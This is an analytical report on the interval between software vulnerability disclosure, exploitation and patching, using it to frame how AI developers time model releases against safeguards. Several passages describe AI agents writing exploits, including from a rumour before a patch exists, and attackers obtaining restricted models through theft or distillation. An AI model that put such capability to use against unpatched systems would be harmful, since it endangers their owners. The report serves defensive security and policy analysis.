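# The interval between AI capabilities and their safeguards: evidence from software vulnerabilities

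## What is the interval between a capability and its safeguards?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not authorise, such as reading private files or running commands on somebody else's machine. For more than twenty years, security researchers have recorded when people find flaws, when software makers repair them, when attackers begin to use them, and how long the repairs take to reach the machines that need them. Repairs often arrive late. A machine's exposure interval is the time during which attackers can use a flaw and the machine still lacks protection against it.

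AI developers now face the same kind of interval. Some models can find software flaws and write working attacks. Attackers can use that ability as soon as they get access to it, but safeguards against misuse and fixes for the vulnerable software may come later.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins when a software maker, the vendor, ships a program that contains it. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) counts flaws from that point, so it excludes mistakes that never leave the developer's test machines. Years may pass before anyone notices the flaw. A well-meaning finder then reports it privately to the vendor, which writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Disclosure is the publication of the flaw, usually with a CVE identifier, its number in the common public register. An exploit is a working program or method that uses the flaw to gain access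 or do damage. The patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it, so the danger lasts until every affected machine has the patch or goes out of use.

People who find a software flaw usually give the vendor a set time to patch it before they publish the details. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if the vendor finishes early. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, also sets 90 days but waits only 30 after a patch. The wait after a patch gives users time to update before attackers read the details.

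Zero-day exploitation means attacks that begin on or before the day a flaw is disclosed; n-day exploitation means attacks that begin after it. According to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the name "zero-day" comes from the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras also draw the line at disclosure, but RAND and the Google Threat Intelligence Group draw it at the public release of a patch. If attackers first exploit a flaw three days after it is disclosed, and there is still no patch, the attack is n-day by the first definition and zero-day by the second. Disclosure is the more practical line because far more flaws have a date for it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 exploited flaws, of which 98% had a dated disclosure and only 15.7% a dated patch.

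An exploit can go from zero-day to n-day. The US National Security Agency knew of EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for years before a leak forced it to warn Microsoft. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against hundreds of thousands of computers. By then the exploit was no longer secret, and WannaCry succeeded because the computers' owners had not installed the patch.

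### Why the order of the dates matters

Suppose 10,000 machines run the same file-sharing program, which has had a flaw for three years.

| Day | What happens | Machines without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher finds the flaw and reports it to the vendor | 10,000 |
| 60 | The vendor releases a patch and discloses the flaw | 10,000 |
| 65 | The quickest owners install the patch | 5,000 |
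| 70 | Someone publishes an exploit, and attacks begin within hours | 5,000 |
| 90 | Most of the other owners install the patch | 1,000 |
| 360 | The last owners install it | 0 |

Before day 0 the machines are vulnerable but, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows about the flaw. From day 0 to day 60 they are safe only if the flaw stays secret and no attacker finds it independently. Disclosure ends the secrecy. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to see what the vendor changed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical model of how AI developers release their models, treats this comparison as a shortcut to an exploit. From day 70 every machine without the patch is exposed to attack.

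The 5,000 machines patched on day 65 have no exposure. The next 4,000 are exposed for 20 days each, or 80,000 machine-days, and the last 1,000 for 290 days each, or 290,000 machine-days. Those last 1,000, a tenth of the machines, account for nearly four-fifths of the total of 370,000.

If the vendor needs another 60 days and everything after the report also slips by 60 days, the total stays at 370,000 machine-days. If instead only the first attack moves, from day 70 to day 40, it comes before the patch and the total rises to 645,000. Of these machine-days, 200,000 fall before the patch is available, so even the most careful owner cannot avoid them by updating. The risk with a slow vendor is that attackers have longer to find the flaw themselves and may attack before the patch is released.

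The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American clearing house for reports of flaws, has turned this idea into a formal scale. Its *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* lists six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place on users' machines, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) keeps only 70, because its model rules out the rest, such as those in which users install a fix before the vendor has written it. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* then states twelve preferences about which events should come before others.

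The timeline in the table satisfies nine of the twelve. If the first attack came on day 40, it would satisfy six. The worst possible order, in which attacks come first and the vendor learns of the flaw only after the public does, satisfies none. A timeline can satisfy all twelve only if the fix is on users' machines before the public learns of the flaw. Few vendors can manage this, as CERT/CC concedes, because most depend on users to install the fix.

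One weakness of the scale for this report is that it treats installation as a single event, when in practice each machine has its own installation date. According to Murphy and Stone, the American credit-reporting firm Equifax began patching at once after a warning in March 2017 and thought it had finished within days. It had patched nearly all of its systems but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million people.

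### The same interval for an AI model

AI developers have themselves drawn the comparison with computer security. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

An AI model has its own set of dates. The first is when it gains a capability in training, though its developer may notice only in later tests. The others are when someone outside the company gets access to the model, when the developer adds safeguards, and when people repair what the capability could be used to attack. Safeguards are measures on the model or on access to it that limit misuse, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and identity checks. For a model that finds software flaws, repair means patching each flaw on each affected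 machine.

A safeguard limits the use of one model but leaves the flaw open to anyone who can find it by hand or with a different model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists several ways well-resourced attackers can get a different model: stealing the model's parameters, training a copy on its answers, buying access through middlemen, or using a comparable model released abroad. Patches protect against all of these attackers, but they are slow. Landolt and colleagues note that an attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit and strike, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the same model on the same day, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete.

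A developer can put these dates in three orders. One is to release first, giving the public the model as soon as it works and adding safeguards as misuse comes to light. Ordinary users benefit at once, but so do attackers, who can use the model against outside software however well or poorly protected it is at the time.

Under "safeguards first", the developer withholds the model until its safeguards hold up in tests. Waiting does not by itself fix flaws in other software, so they will all still be there if the safeguards later fail or a competitor releases a similar model without any. Landolt and colleagues make the related point that an embargo, in which nobody outside the developer gets the new model, leaves attackers and defenders equal, both with the previous generation of tools.

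In a defenders-first release, a group of vetted defenders gets the model before the public, as about 50 organisations did when Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026. They use the head start to find and patch flaws, while the developer can work on safeguards. According to Commey, this succeeds only if the defenders have their protection in place before the public release and before attackers obtain a comparable ability in some other way. Finding flaws and writing patches is not enough, because the patches must also be installed. In the invented case, a head start that ended on day 70 would have protected half the machines.

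### What the interval costs, and what delay costs

The cost of an exposure interval is the number of machines exposed, times the days they stay exposed, times the daily chance that an attack on one machine succeeds, times the damage from each break-in. If the daily chance is one in 10,000 and each break-in does $20,000 of damage, the 370,000 machine-days in the invented case come to 37 expected break-ins and $740,000. With the first attack on day 40, the same rates give about 65 break-ins and $1.29 million.

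In real cases the chance changes from week to week, so the total harm should be calculated by working out the product for each day and adding up the days. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier plots danger against time and takes the area under the curve as the thing to reduce. He expected the steepest rise when someone writes a tool that exploits the flaw automatically, since people with no skill can then use it. An early case that fits is a flaw in phf, a small program that came with common web servers. Details of the flaw appeared in February 1996, and instructions for correcting it followed within weeks. Arbaugh and colleagues found few break-ins until someone wrote a script to exploit it in June. The rate climbed steeply only in August, and break-ins went on until November 1998. Bilge and Dumitras, whose results Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise,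 found that the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.

The $1.29 million figure probably overstates the number of break-ins, because only a few attackers would have had the exploit between day 40 and day 70. It could still be too low in dollar terms, because people who hold a private exploit can save it for the most valuable targets.

Landolt and colleagues use nearly the same product. In their model, the defender's loss from each strike is the full damage of an attack times the share of machines still unpatched, and that share shrinks at a steady rate once the patch ships. This assumption favors the defender because the share reaches zero on schedule, whereas in the invented case the machines patched late caused most of the exposure.

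Delaying a model's release also forgoes the good it would have done in the meantime. This loss can be estimated in the same way, from the number of people who would have used the model, the days they wait and the value each would have got from a day's use. The estimate depends on whose losses are counted. Landolt and colleagues weigh the defenders' welfare against the developer's opportunity cost of releasing late. Commey takes society's perspective and counts benefits to users at large, including privacy, competition and local control, then subtracts a separate one-time loss for releases that cannot be reversed. A developer's lost sales could be much larger or smaller than that broader benefit, so they are a poor measure of it.

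Delaying a model's release can itself weaken security. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program but is not among the defenders chosen for access goes without a tool that might have found a flaw in it. Commey argues that if attackers get a substitute sooner than such maintainers do, withholding the model delays the maintainers more than the attackers it was meant to stop. Commey does not conclude that open release is better, because it would also equip the many less capable attackers who would never have found a substitute.

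Software flaws are the best-measured case of such an interval. Hundreds of thousands are publicly known, each normally with a number and a date, and several organisations catalogue the ones attackers use. These records still have large gaps. None of the 3,758 exploited flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied had a recorded date for the report to the vendor, and 1,041 of the supposed exploitation dates were days when a catalogue listed or imported a whole batch, so the real attacks had begun earlier, often by years. Software is also an unusually favourable case for defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that it can be distributed over the internet at little cost. They contrast this with a published method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key, where the only full remedy was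 to replace the master-key system, and with viruses that have no vaccine. Applying a lesson from software to dangers like these requires a separate argument.

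## How soon after disclosure do attackers have a working exploit?

When attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw, the first known attack now tends to come within days of disclosure. For a large minority of these flaws, it comes on the same day or earlier. The companies that track attacks mostly agree that the delay has shrunk since 2018, but their figures for the 2018 delay differ by a factor of twelve.

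Time to exploit is the number of days from disclosure to the first known attack, although some companies count from the patch instead. It is negative when the attack came first. The figures leave out flaws with no known attack, so they cover only about 1.5% of published flaws, according to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the guide to a website that tracks the delay. A median of five days therefore means that half of the flaws known to have been attacked were attacked by the fifth day after disclosure, not half of all new flaws.

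### The main series

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, publishes the mean number of days from the release of a patch to the first attack it knows of. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives means of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Mandiant's figure for 2020 and early 2021 was 44. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, where a negative number means that the first known attack came before the patch on average.

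The Zero Day Clock starts counting when a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database and normally stops when the flaw enters one of two public catalogues of exploited flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs one, and the company VulnCheck runs the other, which is larger. The Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE identifiers.

| Year | Mandiant: mean days from patch | Zero Day Clock: median days from disclosure | Zero Day Clock: mean days | Zero Day Clock: share at zero days or less |
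|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2019 | 63 | 485 | 613 | 22% |
| 2020 | 44 | 231 | 487 | 23% |
| 2021 | 32 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2022 | 32 | 68 | 263 | 34% |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | −7 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% |

Another security company, Rapid7 (2026), measures the time from a flaw's publication until CISA lists it as exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5 over the same period, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. CISA needs evidence of an attack before it lists a flaw, so the attacks must have begun earlier than these figures suggest.

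VulnCheck publishes the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack surfaced in 2025, and put the share at 28.96%, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck's median time from CVE publication to listing was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, far longer than the medians from Rapid7 or the Zero Day Clock.

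The shortest figure comes from Microsoft. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in October that the median time from a flaw's discovery "in the wild" to its weaponisation had fallen to well below 24 hours. That interval runs from discovery, which can come long before disclosure, to the point when an attack is ready, which may be before anyone uses it. A second figure in the same Microsoft report is easier to compare with the other series. In a November summary, Microsoft (2026) puts the time from disclosure to exploitation at "single-digit days" and notes that CISA listed more than 110 flaws between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure.

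### Why 2018 can read 63 days or 771

Mandiant publishes a mean and the Zero Day Clock leads with a median, but this cannot explain the gap between their figures. A few very late attacks pull a mean upwards, and the Clock's own mean for 2018 is even higher than its median, at 830 days. Comparing medians would not close the gap either. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant. Attackers first used 58% of them before the patch, so the median attack came before the patch seven years before Mandiant's mean reached −7 days. The mean was presumably so much higher because of a few very late attacks, such as the first known attacks, in 2019, on two flaws with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012.

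Most of the gap comes from the date at which each count stops. CISA opened its catalogue only in November 2021, so a flaw published on the last day of 2018 could not enter it for more than 1,000 days, even if attackers used the flaw immediately. For flaws published before 2022, the Clock fills in some earlier dates from a VulnCheck database of exploit code, which probably lowered its median for 2018 to 771 days. That median still reflects when record-keeping began more than how slow attackers were. The VulnCheck dates also record when exploit code appeared, and the attacks may have happened at a different time.

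Recent years have the opposite problem, because nobody has followed the flaws for long. Half of the exploited flaws from 2018 had a delay of at least 771 days. No flaw from 2025 could yet have had a delay that long, since even one published on 1 January 2025 had been public for only 495 days at the Clock's last audit, on 11 May 2026. The median delays for recent years will rise as the Clock records later first attacks. It has 483 exploited flaws for 2025, about 261 of them with a delay of zero days or less. About 40 more flaws from that year with a late first attack would lift the median above zero.

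The starting date is also unreliable. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that the date of a CVE entry is often not the date on which the flaw became public. In an extreme case, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Smaller errors can make an n-day attack look like a zero-day attack. If a researcher publishes a flaw on 1 March, attacks begin on 10 March and the CVE entry appears on 20 March, the true delay is nine days, but counting from the CVE entry gives −10.

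Jericho found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the Clock but only 89 in VulnDB, a commercial database that records actual disclosure dates. Jericho works on VulnDB, so this is a competitor's criticism, and the two databases also cover different flaws. Still, the error Jericho describes would inflate the Clock's zero-day count.

The answer depends a good deal on the catalogue used. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws, against 82 in CISA's list. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495. A small list probably favours flaws that drew quick and obvious attacks, while a large one includes more old and obscure cases.

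Grouping also explains why VulnCheck reports 29% for 2025 while the Clock, which draws on VulnCheck's catalogue, reports 54%. VulnCheck groups flaws by the year in which someone first saw an attack. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025 therefore counts towards VulnCheck's 2025 figures, with a delay of six years, whereas the Clock would put it under 2019. VulnCheck's method describes the mix of old and new flaws that attackers turn to in a given year, while the Clock's describes what happens to that year's new flaws, provided enough time has passed to see it.

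After these corrections, the fall from 771 days is not believable as a measure of attackers' speed. The decline since 2022 looks more reliable, because CISA's catalogue was open by then and Mandiant's separate records also show a decline, from 32 days to −7. Even so, the difference between a median of 0.5 days and one of 0.0 means little.

### How a mean becomes negative

A mean of −7 days does not imply that attackers typically exploit a flaw a week before its patch, as an example with five invented flaws shows.

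| Flaw | First attack, in days after the patch |
|---|---|
| A | −45 |
| B | −20 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 8 |
| E | 20 |

The five figures add up to −35, so the mean is −7 days. Yet three of the five attacks came after the patch, and the median is 2 days after it. Adding a sixth flaw, F, first attacked 413 days after its patch, raises the mean to 63 days but the median only to 5. In a sample this small, one late attack could account for the whole difference between Mandiant's figures for 2018–19 and 2025.

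Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives two reasons why Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell to five days in 2023. Attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in the sample (70%) before a patch was available, up from 58% in the 2018–19 sample. They also moved faster on flaws that already had a patch. The mean combines these two changes, which call for different defences.

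If every owner had installed each patch within an hour of its release, nobody would have suffered from flaws C, D and E. Owners of machines with flaws A and B would still have been exposed for 45 and 20 days respectively, before a patch existed. Only an earlier patch could have shortened that time, and a vendor cannot write one until somebody notices the flaw or the attack. Until then, owners have to rely on defences that don't require knowing about the flaw, such as keeping a program off the open internet, limiting what an intruder could reach from it, and watching for unusual activity.

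*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's yearly review of the break-ins it investigates, gives another reason to look beyond patches. Espionage groups in particular target network equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. An attack there can go unnoticed for months, so the recorded date of the first attack may be later than the actual date. In 2020, Metrick and colleagues made the same point about their own dates, which they called conservative.

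Quick patching still matters for flaws like A and B, because other attackers usually follow the first one once the patch is out.

### What a patch or an advisory gives away

An attacker who compares a program before and after a patch can ignore nearly all of the code and study the few places that differ. In the words of Microsoft's team of test attackers, "a patch is also a disclosure". Microsoft argues that AI makes the comparison faster and more reliable, so people's protection depends more on how quickly owners install patches than on how quickly vendors release them.

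The advisory, the written notice that comes with a patch, also helps attackers. It normally names the program and the affected versions, describes the kind of mistake, and rates how serious it is, so attackers can judge whether the flaw is worth their time before they look at any code. Researchers sometimes publish a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the flaw.

Attackers were already fast before AI played much of a role. In the sample from 2018–19, they first used 12% of the flaws within a week after the patch and another 15% within a month. Together these are nearly two-thirds of the flaws first used after a patch. Metrick and colleagues also list nine flaws that attackers seem to have used within two days after someone published a proof of concept or an exploit, three of them within one day. They caution that published code does not always make an attack sooner or more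 likely. It probably has the most effect on attacks that do not depend on a user clicking on something.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 real, already public flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The set is small and GPT-4 is far behind current models, but the difference is too large to be chance. The agent was good at turning published information into an attack and poor at finding the flaw in the first place.

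The number of attacks also rises steeply after disclosure, according to a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraș that used records from 11 million computers. Dumitraș writes that the 18 zero-day attacks in those records lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that when a patch revealed a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then slowly declined. When the flaw was already public, releasing a patch reduced the number of attacks. On average, flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks than secret ones. People who install a patch late therefore face more attacks than they would have before its release. This does not show that patches do harm, because the study counted attempted attacks, which fail against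 patched machines.

The time to exploit is therefore a poor guide to harm. Flaw A was first attacked 45 days before the patch, but in that time one careful attacker might have used it against only a dozen victims. Flaw C was first attacked two days after the patch and might have had thousands of victims by the end of the week. In the mean, A still counts as much worse than C.

### Did AI cause the fall?

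Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Mandiant's mean time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to 32 in its figures for 2021–22, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. The mean dropped to five days in 2023, a year before the experiment that tested GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities. Mayoral-Vilches, whose employer, Alias Robotics, develops AI security agents, argues that such agents have overturned the assumptions behind European security law, but concedes that the window "was already closing before agents arrived". Mandiant does not attribute the more recent figures to AI either. Kutscher mentions malicious programs that query language models while they run, but does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

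RAND's 2017 study shows how quickly skilled people could write exploits without AI. In its data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, the median time from a developer finding a flaw to finishing the exploit was 22 days. Developers this skilled therefore did not need 63 days, let alone 771. When the first known attack came months or years after disclosure, the likelier reasons are that attackers had easier targets, capable people had not bothered with the flaw, or nobody had noticed earlier attacks.

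Since such a team took a median of 22 days, an AI agent that wrote exploits instantly would typically have saved it about three weeks. The agent would make a much larger difference to people who could not have written the exploit at all.

RAND also estimated that about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws became public within a year because someone else found them. This suggests it was fairly safe for a researcher to keep a flaw quiet for the usual 90 days before publication. But the estimate counts a second discovery only if the finder made it public, so it leaves out attackers who found the same flaw and kept it secret.

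By 2026 AI systems could write exploits for many real flaws. On ExploitGym, a test of 898 such flaws, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, or 17%. This is best read as a lower limit, since attackers do not need an exploit for every flaw and can retry as often as they can afford to. But the score only measures what the model can do for people with access to it, which Anthropic had restricted. It is not evidence that attackers have used AI to write exploits.

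If attackers were already using such abilities widely, the series for 2026 should show it, but they show only a small change. VulnCheck's 884 exploited flaws for 2025 average 442 per half-year, of which about 128 were attacked on or before the day of the CVE entry. In the first half of 2026 the total was 495, of which about 116 were attacked that early. Early attacks therefore held steady or fell slightly, while the number of flaws first attacked after that day rose by a fifth, from about 314 to 379. The median delay to listing also shrank by a third.

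This is roughly the pattern to expect if AI helps attackers more with published flaws than with secret ones. But the evidence is thin. It covers only one half-year, the catalogue's staff may have become quicker at listing flaws, and some early attacks from 2026 will be discovered only later. More flaws were also published, which gives attackers more to choose from. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) counts 8,539 severe flaws published in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones held roughly steady at 40. If AI had made attackers much more productive by then, the number of newly exploited flaws should have risen too.

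Microsoft gives AI a larger role, saying it lowers the time, skill and cost that an attack requires. Its report also says that AI still directs few attacks and that people steer most complex break-ins. Both can be true, since a person can use AI to write an exploit and then run the attack by hand. Victims would find such a case hard to recognise, and none of the series records which tools an attacker used. The series can show that AI did not start the decline, but they are much less able to show how far it is driving the decline now.

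A report from August 2026 suggests that AI may matter most before users can install a patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had heard about a security problem before its patch was public. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", according to an account quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). Madhavapeddy could have used it well before the patch was available to users. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy was using Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, without the access that Anthropic gives to selected defenders.

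One expert's experience does not show how often this would work, or how well for someone who knows less about the software. But the mechanism is plausible, because a rumour, like a less detailed advisory, identifies which program to search and what kind of mistake to look for, and an agent can search a large program with little effort. The GPT-4 agent of 2024 needed a full description to do well. If newer agents need only a one-sentence rumour, many more people will be able to find a flaw before its patch comes out.

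RAND's low rate of rediscovery is less reassuring in that case, because it describes people who came across the same flaw by chance, whereas someone following a rumour already knows there is something to find. Rumours are also hard to prevent in open-source projects, where volunteers often discuss and test changes in public. Vendors and maintainers usually rely on an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet about a flaw until the patch is ready. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, took Madhavapeddy's point to be that such fast discovery appears incompatible with current open-source embargoes.

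Such an attack would appear in the series as a zero-day, with a negative time to exploit. The series would not distinguish it from an attack by someone who found the flaw unaided, even though better secrecy or a shorter embargo might have prevented it. According to the same reader, Madhavapeddy proposes developing security fixes in private, releasing changes continuously so that a fix does not have to wait for the next version, and having network providers block attacks on a flaw until its patch arrives.

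## How long do flaws stay open after a fix exists?

Organisations typically take one to three months to patch a flaw that attackers already use. Some machines stay unpatched far longer, and some permanently. The first known attack now tends to come within days of disclosure, so most machines still lack the patch when attacks begin.

A patch may pass through three stages before it protects a machine: the vendor writes it, distributors build it into their own products, and the owner installs it. Vendors may find it harder in future to write patches within the usual 90 days. Some software projects pay people who report flaws, but a backlog of reports has forced some of these schemes to close, including the one at cURL, a widely used file-transfer program, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

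Distributors matter because much software contains parts that somebody else wrote. When the maintainers of a shared part fix a flaw, every company that has built the part into a product must release its own update before its customers can install the fix. Spring, a toolkit for writing Java programs, had a serious flaw known as Spring4Shell in 2022. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a study by a company that sells patching tools, gives Spring4Shell a median repair time of 49 days and a mean of 266. The slow cases probably include owners waiting for a supplier's update, but the records do not separate that wait from the owner's own delay.

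### What the installation figures count

The credit-rating agency Moody's gives the longest of the widely quoted figures. Its report *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026) covers about 9,500 companies and public bodies, using data from Bitsight, an affiliate that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. For flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, the median time between Bitsight first detecting a flaw and no longer detecting it was 87 days. The median was 107 days for other flaws and 59 days for those that ransomware gangs use. Moody's published these medians in April 2026 and repeated the first two in October. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, notes that the October report still relies on data from February.

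Bitsight scans networks only from outside, so when it stops detecting a flaw, the owner may have patched it or may have put the machine behind a firewall. Bitsight also tends to detect a new flaw days or weeks after disclosure, so the typical delay counted from disclosure is longer than 87 days.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. It also covers flaws in CISA's catalogue, but it counts the days from detection until a flaw is "fully patched", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations in the data fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median presumably covers only the fully fixed flaws, since more than half of all the flaws had no end date to count to.

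The security-testing company Edgescan measures the time from the first detection of a flaw until it has confirmed the repair. Its *Vulnerability Statistics Report 2025* (2025) gives a 2024 mean of 63 days for software firms, the quickest of the industries it lists, and 104 days for construction firms. These means exclude flaws that are still open, and firms with more than 1,000 employees left open 45.4% of the flaws found over twelve months. Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) shows that the mean for serious flaws in web applications and the interfaces between programs fell from 74 days to 55.

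| Source | Days | What it measures | Does it include flaws still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody’s | 87 (median) | First detection from outside until the flaw disappears from view | Yes |
| Verizon | 43 (median) | Detection until full repair | Apparently not |
| Edgescan | 63 (mean, software firms) | Detection until confirmed repair | No |
| Qualys | 9 (median) | Detection until repair on one machine | No |

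Verizon's and Qualys's figures can both be right, even though Qualys supplied much of Verizon's data. Suppose a firm has the same flaw on 100 laptops, patches half of them by day 9 and reaches the last one on day 43. Counting by machine gives a median of 9 days, but patching all of them takes 43. The longer time matters more when an attacker needs only one unpatched laptop to get in.

The share of machines that stay unpatched depends just as much on how it is counted. Qualys finds 9% of cases still open a year after CISA lists a flaw. Tenable, which also contributes to Verizon's data, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that more than half of affected machines are unrepaired in nearly every product category. Tenable compares categories, so a rarely used developer tool can count as much as widely used software. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine, so common software,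 which often updates itself, gets the most weight.

### Why installation is slow

A patch can break the program it repairs, so careful owners test it before installing it. Many also have to stop the program during installation. This causes little disruption on a laptop, and Qualys finds median repair times under 14 days for flaws on users' own machines. Disruption is greater when a whole company depends on the equipment, and the median for a flaw in IOS XE, which runs many Cisco routers and switches, was 232 days.

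Factories have even less freedom to patch quickly. Moody's cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that updates to industrial systems need extensive testing and have to wait for planned maintenance, because they can interrupt production. No updates exist for some older systems, but their owners can replace them or isolate them from the network.

Owners also lose track of the software they run. Attackers got into Equifax through a web application the company had overlooked. Equifax relied on employees to know which version of each program was running where. Murphy and Stone report that auditors had told the company years before the attack to build an accurate inventory and automate its patching. Equifax set deadlines for both and missed them.

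Many organisations do not treat patching as urgent. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and businesses with such a policy may not always follow it. The problem is not new. They also cite 2015 research by Nappa and colleagues as evidence that many companies regularly neglect patches. They call the firms that patch last "trailing-edge organizations" and describe them as short of security staff and dependent on old software.

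Patching late may have made sense for some small firms, because skilled attackers were scarce and a small firm could escape their notice. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each additional attack cheaper. If they are right, the daily chance of attack will also rise most for the machines that stay exposed longest.

Large organisations are more likely to have an old flaw somewhere, but in Moody's sample, repair speed showed no clear link with size. Among the tenth of the sample with the largest number of important internet-facing systems, 78% had an exploited flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. Much of this gap could arise simply because larger organisations have more machines. If each machine has a 1% chance of carrying an old flaw, a firm with 10 machines has about a 10% chance of having at least one,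 and a firm with 150 machines has about a 78% chance.

### Faster patching or slower exploits?

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 0 and the share of machines without it halves every 87 days, as the median from Moody's suggests. An exploit arrives on day d and stays in use. The average exposure per machine is then the area under the curve of unpatched machines from day d onwards. For a half-life of h days, this comes to

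(h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−d/h),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Machines patched before the exploit arrives count as zero.

The average exposure is about 121 days if an exploit appears on day 5, Mandiant's mean for 2023, and 76 days if it appears on day 63, Mandiant's mean for 2018–19. If the patching half-life falls to 30 days, the average exposure with a day-5 exploit drops to 39 days. Without faster patching, the exploit would have to appear on day 148 for the average exposure to be that short.

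Delaying an exploit by one day saves at most one day of exposure per machine, and less as more machines get the patch. Shortening the half-life by one day saves about 1.4 days in the day-5 case, because the saving adds up over the later halvings. Defenders also have far more control over their own patching than over when attackers finish an exploit. But an exploit that arrives 20 days before the patch adds 20 days to every machine's exposure, whatever the half-life.

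The calculation assumes that every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day. In practice, that chance varies widely between machines. For the year to October 2025, Qualys tracked the share of cases still open after CISA listed a flaw, and the half-life in each period can be calculated from its figures.

| Days after listing | Share open at start and end | Half-life in that period |
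|---|---|---|
| 7 to 28 | 68.1% to 35.0% | 22 days |
| 28 to 91 | 35.0% to 20.6% | 82 days |
| 91 to 182 | 20.6% to 13.4% | 147 days |
| 182 to 364 | 13.4% to 9.0% | 317 days |

Machines that are easy to patch are fixed early, which leaves the difficult ones. Suppose that a tenth of machines have a half-life of two years and the rest have one of 76 days. The overall median is still 87 days, so the median from a survey like Moody's would not be enough to distinguish this case from the simple one, in which all machines have the same half-life.

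| Half-life of the machines | Average exposure, exploit on day 5 | Average exposure, exploit on day 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 87 days for all | 121 days | 76 days |
| 30 days for all | 39 days | 10 days |
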